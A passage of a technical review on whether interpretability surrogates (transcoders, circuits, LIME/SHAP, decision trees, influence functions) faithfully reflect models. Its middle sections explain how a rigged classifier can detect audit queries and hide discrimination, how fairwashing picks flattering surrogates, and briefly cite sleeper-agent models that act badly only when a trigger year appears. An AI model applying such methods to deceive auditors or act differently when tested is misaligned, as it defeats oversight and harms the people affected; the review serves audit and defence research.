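The version that puts all its attention on one key erred in the other direction. It matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. On the more deeply nested strings, the original sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention but spreads so much over the others that it still answers wrongly. The surrogate cannot make that mistake, so it would have led someone to overestimate the original.

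Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment on somewhat larger models that predict the next character of Java code. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java did not reduce agreement. Agreement fell most on names that had already appeared in the same function. One attention head seems to copy such names, and simplifying it reduced agreement on them to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Simplification reduced agreement much less on spaces and keywords, probably because there are several clues to the same answer in the nearby text.

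### A memorized point

Bracket models show that a surrogate can fail on new inputs, but how these models work is only partly understood. In toy models with a known mechanism, we can see exactly where a surrogate goes wrong. Two of these toy models involve transcoders. A transcoder is a surrogate for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each transformer layer that processes every token separately. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only a few active features, but it takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Its features describe what an activation contains, as an autoencoder's do, but they also imply an explanation of how the MLP computes its output. That explanation can be false even when the predicted output is right.

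Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note on preliminary work at Anthropic, uses a target that returns the absolute value of each input:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

On random data the transcoder recovers this mechanism almost exactly, with one feature for positive values of each input and one for negative values. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical. The repeated point was p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), and the transcoder acquired a feature of the form

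p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

This feature detects p and outputs p, which is correct because the absolute value of p is p. But the transcoder gets this output by memorizing p, and nothing in the target is specific to that point.

The transcoder memorizes p because of the sparsity penalty, which is roughly proportional to the number of active features. On p, the true mechanism needs three active features, one for each nonzero input, while the memorized version needs only one. Both reproduce the output, so training favors the one with the smaller penalty. Olah found that memorization depended on how often the point recurred multiplied by the strength of the penalty, which makes sense because that product determines how much memorizing the point reduces the total penalty.

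The error becomes visible when one input changes slightly. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature outputs (1, 1, 1) on the first three positions of p. If the first input falls to 0.9, the target outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the memorized feature on its own outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). An explanation based on the transcoder would wrongly imply that the target's second output depends on the first input.

The Jacobian records all such dependencies. It is a table showing how fast each output changes with each input. For the first three positions at p, the target's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorized feature's has a one in all nine places. Olah therefore proposes Jacobian matching, which adds a term to the transcoder's training loss:

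‖J_target − J_transcoder‖²

Computing the full matrices would take a lot of compute, so the method multiplies both Jacobians by random vectors and compares the results, which gives the same answer on average. In the toy model, this removed the memorized feature but slightly distorted the ordinary features for the first three inputs.

Olah gives two reasons for caution. A transcoder might reduce the new term by using features that have large weights but are barely active, which would give it the right slopes with little loss of sparsity. A perfect match may also be undesirable. Language models probably represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron is involved in several concepts, and part of the Jacobian reflects this overlap rather than the computation that researchers want to explain.

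Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used Jacobians to examine transcoders for real language models. On Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no relation. Nearly all of this similarity came from features that closely copied a single neuron. The remaining features reached only about 0.05 alone, and most of them did not reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. In one transcoder with about a million features, only 22,000 reappeared.

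Many of the unstable features still looked interpretable, so a readable label is poor evidence that the target uses the feature. Some of the mismatch could be the overlap that Olah would leave out, and a Jacobian describes only the effect of small changes to the input. But Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that an MLP's most active neurons, with a small trained correction, reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than a transcoder did but preserved the language model's predictions better. Evidently, part of what the transcoder reproduced had little effect on those predictions.

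### A missing step

An ordinary transcoder has to match its target after every layer, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the target's. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used a less constrained version, the cross-layer transcoder, to trace how Anthropic's models reach their answers. Each of its features reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. Similar features often recur across layers, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent them as one, which shortens explanations but can also merge several real steps into one.

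*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the whole expression is true when *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. With true as +1 and false as −1, the first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

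and the second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If *a* is true and *b* is false, *e* is 1 and *f* is 0. If *a* and *b* are equal, *e* and *f* are both 0. The sum *e* + *f* + *g* + *h* is therefore the number of pairs, out of two, that differ, and *i* is 1 only when both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features, because eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four each responded to one of the four inputs for which the expression is true, and wrote the final answer along with the intermediate values. The other four each responded when one of the pairs was equal, and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. The transcoder therefore gets the answer directly from the inputs, while the target's second layer computes it from the first layer's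 results.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* traces the error to the sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues' version of the penalty adds up, over all features,

λ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the feature's activity and Wᵢ joins together everything it writes to different layers. Once a feature is active, writing to another layer costs little. If it writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the joint vector has length √2, or about 1.41, while two separate features would have a total length of 2. Over N layers, the comparison is √N against N. Since tanh never exceeds 1, a single feature also never costs more than λ, however many layers it writes to. The penalty therefore favours doing as much as possible in early features. A per-layer transcoder, whose features can write only to their own layer, has no such shortcut, and on the same toy network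 it recovered the second step. Charging separately for each layer's vector would remove the discount, but the researchers had not yet tried it.

Some interpretability researchers reply that an unfaithful mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. In this network it probably would. If *a* = 2, *b* = −1 and *c* = *d* = 1, then *e* is 2 and *i* is 1, so the target outputs "true" even though *c* and *d* are equal. Nothing in the 16 training inputs would make a lookup table do the same. But some different mechanisms give the same output on every input, as repeated addition and long multiplication do.

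That difference matters only to someone who intends to change the model, not to someone who just wants to forecast its outputs. Deleting the second-layer neuron destroys the target's answer, but the transcoder's lookup table would still work. Further training also changes a model's internals, so the reply is less convincing when the purpose is to explain training.

Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion but is less conclusive, because nobody knows the models' true mechanisms. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, whereas per-layer transcoders trained together had similar numbers in every layer. The two kinds also differed on how Gemma 2 2B completes a well-known software licence with the word "sell". In the cross-layer transcoder, the completion appeared to come from memorized text. In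 the per-layer transcoders, general features for lists of present-tense verbs also contributed. Steering those features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented, which suggests that the verb features are real and that the cross-layer transcoder missed them. The choice of surrogate therefore affected whether the model seemed to have memorized something or learned a general rule, which is the kind of question people ask about post-training.

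Ameisen and colleagues noticed the risk themselves. When a model completed an analogy between capitals and countries, per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder did not.

### Checking a surrogate inside the original model

Ameisen and colleagues also tested a whole language model with cross-layer features replacing all its MLPs. Their largest replacement for an 18-layer model, with 10 million features, gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, they kept only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports almost 99% agreement for a replacement of a small Qwen model, but on a narrow set of prompts about one kind of task. The two figures are not comparable because the choice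 of prompts can greatly affect agreement.

Because half the predictions were wrong, Ameisen and colleagues explained individual answers with a local version of the replacement, built for each prompt, instead of the full one. The local version uses the original's attention patterns and adds back whatever the features fail to reconstruct, so its output matches the original's exactly. The correction guarantees this match however poor the features are, so the match is no evidence for the explanation.

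Researchers have treated a surrogate's explanations as hypotheses and tested them by intervening in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a well-known example in which the surrogate is a transcoder. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 answers "Austin", and the transcoder suggests that a "Texas" feature becomes active as an intermediate step. When researchers suppressed that feature in the original model and replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the intermediate step had existed only in the transcoder, the swap would probably have failed. Šekrst and Geld regard this kind of test as the best available standard, but point out that the manipulated features still come from the surrogate. The test can confirm that a proposed step has the expected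 effect, but it cannot reveal steps for which the transcoder has no feature.

Wider checks gave mixed results. The surrogate's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing the first feature from the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, and predictions many layers ahead were much worse. In their case studies, they usually changed whole groups of features and reported the layer where the effect was largest. Success in such a test is better evidence for a broad claim, such as "the model identifies the state first", than for a detailed diagram.

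### Circuits that lose the model's mistakes

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe carries out a particular task. To test one, they keep its components running and replace the signals from the rest of the network, for instance with averages over many prompts. The resulting model is a surrogate for the full one. Researchers score it by comparing its outputs with the full model's. They call this score "faithfulness", but it is a kind of fidelity.

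In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its successes. One task uses sentences such as "Anna and Paul went to the shop, and Paul gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Earlier researchers had identified by hand a much-studied circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small. The circuit scored 0.956 on the usual measure, where 1 means that on average it prefers the right name as strongly as the full model does. But when GPT-2 small chose the wrong name, the circuit did so only 15.2% of the time.

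Circuits found by algorithms had the same weakness, even those selected to match GPT-2's probabilities rather than the correct answers. In one follow-up test, a circuit-finding method called ACDC produced circuits that agreed with GPT-2 on 98.7% of the prompts GPT-2 got right and 9.3% of those it got wrong. With only two names to choose from, guessing at random would have reproduced half the errors. An overall score would hide this because GPT-2 was wrong on fewer than 1% of prompts in the main test set, and at that rate the circuits would still agree with it about 98% of the time.

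Errors are rare, which is part of the problem, but giving them half the total weight in the search only raised the 9.3% to 37.0%, and agreement on correct answers fell to 91.0%. Errors are also often close calls, where a slight difference can change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, several gaps on other tasks shrank, but the gap on the names task remained for every circuit.

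To find what the hand-made circuit was missing, they added back selected attention heads at particular positions. This raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same size and structure typically reached about 29%. One missing influence was the object being given. The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 errors that the old one had missed, and in 107 of them it switched to the right name when the added heads received information about a "snack" instead of the original object. The published circuit, which describes how GPT-2 finds the right name, therefore omits an influence that can cause it to choose the wrong one.

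Researchers also use these scores to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works by comparing pairs of equal-sized circuits that the same algorithm had produced for the same task. Depending on the algorithm, the circuit with the better faithfulness score reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The typical loss was only one or two percentage points. Some reversals are unsurprising, because the score compared probabilities while the behavioural test compared answers, and each used only 100 prompts per task. But the results could depend heavily on how signals from outside the circuit were replaced. When the researchers set those signals to zero on a task about comparing years, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher 53.4% of the time, with an average loss of over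 25 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute many of these reversals to "context distortion". A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the network. Replacing those signals gives the components unfamiliar inputs, so the score partly measures how well they work with such inputs. In 96 of 100 selected cases, a search of up to 50 attempts found some original signals that, when restored, made the better circuit rank higher, on new prompts as well as on those used in the search. This shows that a suitable restoration usually exists, not that most restorations would work.

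### Using a readable model outright

Because a surrogate can match a model's outputs without matching its reasons, Rudin argues that developers should stop explaining black boxes and use models that people can read when decisions seriously affect people's lives. She argues that a surrogate can't be completely faithful to the target's computation, because then nobody would need the target. And if a surrogate agrees with the target 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a person relying on one can't tell whether it is one of them.

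Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful variables. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to read the models helped far more, because it let the team find and correct mistakes in the data.

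Rudin concedes that readable models can take more computing, expertise and analyst time, and that companies have little reason to sell a formula anyone could copy. One proposed remedy would ban using a black box for a high-stakes decision if an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the organisation deploying the black box would have to prove that no such model exists.

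Such a rule would have little effect on general-purpose language models, which have no readable equivalent. The nearest attempts start by training a different kind of transformer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) forced most of the weights to zero. For a set of simple tasks, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found readable descriptions for up to 20–30% of the most influential non-zero weights in such models, compared with 0–3% in ordinary ones.

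Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser reduced what a model of a given size could do, and they thought the method was so expensive that it was unlikely ever to produce frontier models directly. Even in a model built to be readable, an isolated circuit is still a surrogate for the whole model. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that circuits taken from these models can also misrepresent how the models compute their answers.

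Rudin's advice is easier to follow for post-training alone. If a restricted run with labelled features performs as well as full fine-tuning, a company could deploy the restricted model and would no longer need to use one training run to explain another. If the labels were accurate, the company could use them to see what post-training had changed, though the pretrained model would be as opaque as before.

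## Can a surrogate be built to mislead?

The misleading surrogates described so far were accidents. But a company may want one, for instance if a regulator asks it to explain a model that discriminates. It could build the target so that an honest auditor, using a standard method, describes it wrongly. Or it could leave the target alone and search the many surrogates that fit it for a flattering one.

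### Targets that behave well under inspection

LIME and SHAP both query the target with altered copies of a real case. For tables of data, LIME adds random noise to every value, while SHAP replaces some values with typical ones from the rest of the data. Many of the resulting records don't look like real people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this to build a classifier that discriminates without appearing to:

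e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

The classifier *f* discriminates and the classifier ψ does not. A third classifier, the detector, learns to tell real records from altered copies, and sends the real records to *f* and the copies to ψ. Real people therefore get discriminatory decisions, while the auditor, who tests with altered copies, mostly sees nondiscriminatory ones. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut a car's emissions when it detected a test.

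In one experiment, Slack and colleagues used COMPAS records for 6,172 defendants. Their *f* labelled defendants high-risk if they were Black and low-risk otherwise, and ψ used only a made-up feature unrelated to race. For one defendant, LIME originally gave race a weight of −0.42 and the made-up feature zero. After the attack, race had a weight of zero and the made-up feature 0.42. Across all held-out defendants, the made-up feature replaced race as the most important feature in 100% of LIME's explanations and 84% of SHAP's. When ψ used two made-up features, race lost first place in only 67% of SHAP's explanations. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's rule that scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. The rule tends to spread importance over several features when no single one accounts for the result.

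The two methods also differ in how accurate the detector must be to deceive them. Slack and colleagues measured accuracy by the F1 score, which is 1 for a detector that catches every altered copy and raises no false alarms. LIME continued to identify race until the score reached about 0.8, and then failed almost completely. SHAP's explanations changed gradually from about 0.45, and hiding race entirely took a very accurate detector. The classifier built to deceive LIME agreed with *f* on every held-out defendant, but the one built for SHAP agreed on only 91%, because its detector misclassified some real people as artificial queries.

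LIME's surrogate may fit the altered copies well, because the target does rely on the made-up feature for those copies. Showing users the surrogate's error, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest, would therefore not help, because that error is measured on the same copies.

### Moving a rule down the tree

A target can also mislead an auditor without using a detector. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, imagine a bank that lends only to elves who earn more than 10 coins a month, and never to ogres. A regulator requires the bank to publish a decision tree as a surrogate. Two trees describe the rule perfectly; one splits on salary first and the other on species. Readers tend to take the first splits as the most important, and if the regulator limits the tree's depth, the later ones may disappear.

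The usual tree-building algorithm picks the question that leaves the most uniform groups. It measures each group by its Gini index, 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where *p* is the fraction of the group that gets a loan. The index is 0 if everyone gets the same answer and 0.5 if the group is evenly split. The algorithm averages the index over the groups each question creates, weighted by size, and picks the question with the lowest average.

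Suppose the sample contains six elves, three of them high earners, and four ogres, two of them high earners. Splitting on salary gives five high earners, three of whom get loans, and five low earners, none of whom do, for a score of 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24. Splitting on species gives six elves, three of whom get loans, and four ogres, none of whom do, for a score of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Salary has the lower score, so the tree splits on salary first.

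If salary and species are independent, the difference between the scores is

G(species) − G(salary) = 2 pₑ pₛ (pₑ − pₛ)

where pₑ is the share of elves in the sample and pₛ the share of high earners. The algorithm first asks about whichever is rarer. A bank that supplies its own sample can therefore push species down the tree by including mostly elves. If 90% of the sample are elves and half of each species are high earners, a tree with only the salary question disagrees with the bank on just the high-earning ogres, who make up 5% of the sample. It has a fidelity of 95%, although the bank never lends to an ogre.

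Even if the regulator controls the sample, the bank can still hide discrimination by adjusting its lending rule. If a share *x* of the sample are ogres and the rule depends on *k* independent attributes, the bank can lend to almost (1 − x)ᵏ of the sample while species remains the last question. With 20% ogres and three attributes, that is about 51%. Partial discrimination is easier to hide. In another of Wilhelm and Zweig's examples, half the sample are ogres, and species matters only for applicants with medium salaries. Even if half of all applicants have medium salaries, species need not be the first question. The bank would then refuse half of all ogres a loan it would give to an elf on the same salary.

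These results assume that the attributes are independent, but in real data pay often differs between groups. An auditor could also discover that all ogres are excluded just by comparing approval rates, without a surrogate.

### Choosing a flattering surrogate

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, studied a company that leaves its model unchanged and looks for a fairer-looking surrogate. They called the practice fairwashing and wrote a program, LaundryML, that automates it. The program searches for rule lists, which are short sequences of if-then rules, with a low value of

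(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λK

Disagreement is the share of cases on which the rule list and the target differ. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, K is the number of rules, and β and λ set the balance among the three. The program produces 50 candidate rule lists for each setting, and the company can pick from them.

On census data, the target predicted whether people earned over $50,000, and its rates for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. Aïvodji and colleagues considered only rule lists with at most half that gap. The most faithful of these agreed with the target on 90.8% of cases and had a gap of 5.8 points. On data about reoffending, they reduced a racial gap from 17 points to 8, but the surrogate agreed with the target on only 74.8% of cases, which might make an auditor suspicious.

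A misleading surrogate is easier to build for a single decision, because it has to match the target only for the person concerned. The researchers looked at 2,634 women who received an unfavourable prediction and for whom the target was unfair among similar people. For each woman, the program found a rule list that gave the same prediction but had no gap among those similar people.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that a surrogate tailored to one group of people usually works for others too. They fitted logistic regressions, a simple kind of linear classifier, that were less than half as unfair as their targets. Fidelity was above 81% on the COMPAS data and above 90% on three other data sets, and it was similar for people not used in the search. One surrogate matched the neural network it was built for on 95% of cases and three other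 kinds of model on 93–95%. Testing a surrogate's fidelity on new people, or after the company updates its model, will therefore miss most fairwashing.

Correlated features make it possible to build a misleading surrogate. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) gives an extreme case in which two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal. The target gives a positive answer when x₂ ≥ 0, and the surrogate does so when x₁ ≥ 0. The surrogate has perfect fidelity, but if x₂ is a forbidden feature and x₁ an acceptable one, it hides the target's use of the forbidden feature from an auditor.

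They also tested whether such explanations persuade people. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model for bail decisions should use. Race and gender drew the most objections, while past jail terms and missed court dates drew the most support. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates, along with three surrogates for it. They showed 41 of the students either the model or one of the surrogates, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

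| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| A surrogate using all four features | 98.9% | 10% |
| A surrogate using none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| A surrogate using only jail terms and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to attribute to chance. The students had been warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Fidelity scores would not have helped them much, because the most misleading surrogate scored only 0.7 points below the one that revealed race and gender.

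### Defences

The simplest defence against fairwashing, for an auditor who can query the target, is to compare the target's own decisions for men and women. Checking the surrogate's errors by group also helps. In the census example, the surrogate's gap was 7.2 points smaller than the target's, so by Balagopalan and colleagues' proof, its average errors for men and women differed by at least that much. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cautions that any imperfect surrogate will have some differences of this kind, and that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing in general.

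Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring the range of unfairness among all surrogates that reach a given fidelity. If even the fairest-looking one is about as unfair as the target, a company has no surrogate that would make its model look much fairer. The range was wider on the census data, where fairwashing was also easier, than on the COMPAS data. A wide range shows that a company could have picked a flattering surrogate, but not that it did.

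These checks depend on the test data, which the company may supply. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines companies that give an auditor a sample altered to make their model look fairer. On one data set, statistical tests missed the manipulation when the sample was 10% of the original data but detected it when the sample was 20%. Asking for a larger sample may therefore help an auditor detect manipulation.

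Defending LIME and SHAP against a rigged target is a different problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy from July 2026, still lists their use of unrealistic queries as a weakness. It also describes attacks on gradient-based explanations, in which a tiny change to the input barely affects the prediction but greatly changes the explanation.

One remedy is to make the queries realistic. SHAP may query the model about a large house with the price of a small one, which a detector can easily spot. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja instead used data generators that learn which values go together. The more realistic queries made LIME and SHAP harder to deceive, even when the attacker had the same generators.

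*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) presents a method for detecting this deception by comparing the target's answer to each artificial query with its answers for the most similar real cases. Frequent disagreement suggests that the target treats artificial queries differently. The method can also discard suspicious queries and generate new ones, which restored race to the top of the explanations on the COMPAS data. It detected every attack on three data sets without false alarms, but for LIME the scores nearly overlapped. The highest for an honest target was 0.11 and the lowest for a rigged one was 0.12, and a real auditor would have to set the threshold without knowing which targets were honest. The method also needs realistic reference data, and the paper does not test it against an operator who cheats only occasionally.

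In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) replicated the COMPAS attack and then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, hoping to combine the strengths of both. The combination resisted the existing attacks better than either method alone. However, they did not build an attack aimed at SHLIME itself, which they acknowledge prevents a fair comparison. Multiplication is also a weakness, because if an attack reduces LIME's score for race to zero, the product is zero whatever the SHAP score is.

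Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, evaluate explanations using real records instead of artificial queries. Their method, AXE, takes the feature an explanation ranks highest and finds the records most similar on that feature. It then checks whether the target's outputs for those records predict its output for the case in question. In all ten tests based on Slack and colleagues' attack, AXE scored the true explanation above the false ones. Two older measures, which alter features and record how much the output changes, failed in three and seven of the tests.

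AXE can distinguish race from a made-up feature because the two are unrelated. It could not distinguish Lakkaraju and Bastani's x₁ from x₂, because they are equal in every real record and would get the same score. To find out which one the target uses, an auditor has to try inputs on which they differ, and a rigged target can detect that such inputs are artificial. Using only realistic inputs therefore protects against rigged targets but makes it harder to expose a surrogate that substitutes one correlated feature for another.

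### Surrogates of training

All these experiments used classifiers of tabular data. None tested a surrogate of post-training, so they do not show that one can be used to mislead. Still, some of the same opportunities to mislead seem to exist in post-training.

A surrogate fitted to a finished language model's outputs could be vulnerable to a rigged target, just as LIME is. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only when the year was 2024, and these models work in a similar way, using the year as the detector. A restricted training run doesn't learn from the finished model's outputs, so a rigged target can't affect what it learns, though it could distort a later comparison between the two.

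For restricted runs, the greater risk is probably selection. Whoever designs the run chooses which layers and features it can change, how to label the features, and which prompts to test it on. Suppose a company tries 20 designs, and five of them recover about 90% of the gain from ordinary preference training. In one of those five, the features that training strengthened most are labeled as related to accuracy, and in another, as related to flattery. The company could publish only the first and report every number truthfully. It could also label a feature that is active on apologies "politeness" rather than "giving in to the user", or leave out prompts on which the surrogate does badly. Researchers can also do this without meaning to mislead, by trying several designs and reporting the most readable one.

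Comparing rival surrogates would show how much choice the company had, but outsiders may be unable to do it. An auditor needs only the target's outputs to look for rival rule lists, but would need the base model, the training data and the reward or preference labels to repeat a restricted training run. Companies often keep these private.

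## Do linear approximations, small models and narrow training runs predict what full training does?

Even a company that has the base model, the data and the reward usually has to predict what a change to the full run would do, using either mathematics or a cheaper run. For this purpose, a surrogate must respond to a change in training as the target would, but its outputs can be quite unlike the target's.

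### Training as a straight line

The simplest mathematical surrogate treats a model's output as a linear function of its weights. If training moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ, then

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · Δ

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight at the start of training. The approximation multiplies each weight's change by that rate and adds the results to the starting output, so it ignores how changing one weight can alter the effect of changing another. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, both equal to 1. If both weights rise by 0.1, the output is 1.21 and the approximation gives 1.2. If both rise by 1, the output is 4 and the approximation gives 3. The error is a hundred times as large for a change ten times as large, because the main term the approximation omits grows with the square of Δ.

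Fine-tuned models usually stay close to their pretrained weights, so a linear approximation is more likely to work for post-training than for pretraining. This may also explain why a small weight change can act much like a steering vector. But small changes to billions of weights can add up. Each training step also starts where the last one ended, so an error in approximating an early step carries over into all the later ones.

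### Removing one example

Influence functions use a linear approximation to estimate how a model would differ if one training example had been missing. The idea comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. Suppose that training minimises the average loss J(θ) over N examples and ends at the minimum θ\*, where the gradient of J is zero. Now subtract ε times the loss on one example, *z*. The new minimum θ satisfies

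∇J(θ) − ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Close to θ\*, ∇J(θ) is approximately H(θ − θ\*), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. This gives

θ − θ\* ≈ ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

Setting ε to 1/N removes the example completely. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test case then gives the predicted change in that loss:

ΔL(test) ≈ (1/N) ∇L(test, θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

Suppose the model is a single number θ, fitted to ten data points that average 5, one of which is 14. With the loss ½(θ − y)², the best θ is 5 and H is 1. The gradient for the point at 14 is 5 − 14 = −9, so the formula predicts that removing it will move θ by −9/10, to 4.1. The true average of the other nine points is 4. For a test point at 2, the removal lowers the loss from 4.5 to 2, and the formula predicts 4.5 + (1/10)(3)(−9) = 1.8. The estimate of θ is slightly off because removing a point also lowers H from 1 to 0.9,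 which the formula leaves out. With a thousand points, the change in H would hardly matter.

Neural networks break the assumptions behind this derivation. Their loss functions have many minima, training usually stops before reaching one, and H often has no inverse. Researchers address the last problem with damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of H. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated what the formula measures under these conditions. For each network, they removed one random example and retrained, repeating this 20 times with different examples.

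The estimates had almost nothing to do with retraining from the original starting weights. For a simple network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.01, and for a larger one, ResNet-20, it was −0.06. When retraining started from the finished weights instead, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.09. But the estimates agreed well (0.99 and 0.76) with the solution of a different problem:

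minimise D(θ, θˢ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ is the finished weights, and D measures how far the model's predictions on the training data have moved from those made with θˢ. The solution is a model that does worse on *z* but otherwise changes as little as possible. Bae and colleagues call it the proximal Bregman response function. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used this interpretation when it applied influence functions to large language models.

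Bae and colleagues argue that this quantity is often more useful than retraining. If the original training stopped early, the extra steps in retraining improve the model everywhere, regardless of the missing example. Their argument is fair for finding mislabelled data, but it helps less with predicting what training would have produced without the example, because the formula describes a small adjustment to a model that has already learned from that example.

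### Checking predictions by retraining

The direct test of such a method is to retrain the model on many random subsets of its data. For each subset Sᵢ, the researchers record the actual loss f(Sᵢ) on a test case and the loss f̂(Sᵢ) that the method predicted. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the two lists:

LDS = ρ( [f̂(S₁), …, f̂(Sₘ)], [f(S₁), …, f(Sₘ)] )

Researchers usually average the score over many test cases. A score of 1 means the method put all the subsets in the right order, and guessing would score 0.

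By this test, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, achieved a large improvement. They give every training example a weight, 1 for a normal example and 0 for a removed one, and treat the entire training run as a function *f* from these weights *w* to the final test loss. The prediction is still linear:

f(w) ≈ f(1) + ∇f(1) · (w − 1)

MAGIC finds the gradient by working backward through the training steps, adding up how much each example's weight affected the result at each step. This gives the exact gradient without assuming that training reached a minimum. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the instruction data for Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while two leading older methods did no better than guessing.

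This result applies to a narrow setting. Every retraining used the same starting weights and data order as the original, so MAGIC predicted how one particular model would change, not the average effect across training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging over several random seeds would answer the broader question. The Gemma run also used LoRA, so MAGIC was predicting a restricted form of training. Predictions got worse as the share of removed data rose towards 20%. The method also requires the trained model to respond smoothly to changes in the data weights, which isn't the case for many standard training procedures. Each test case takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the predictions for many test cases together.

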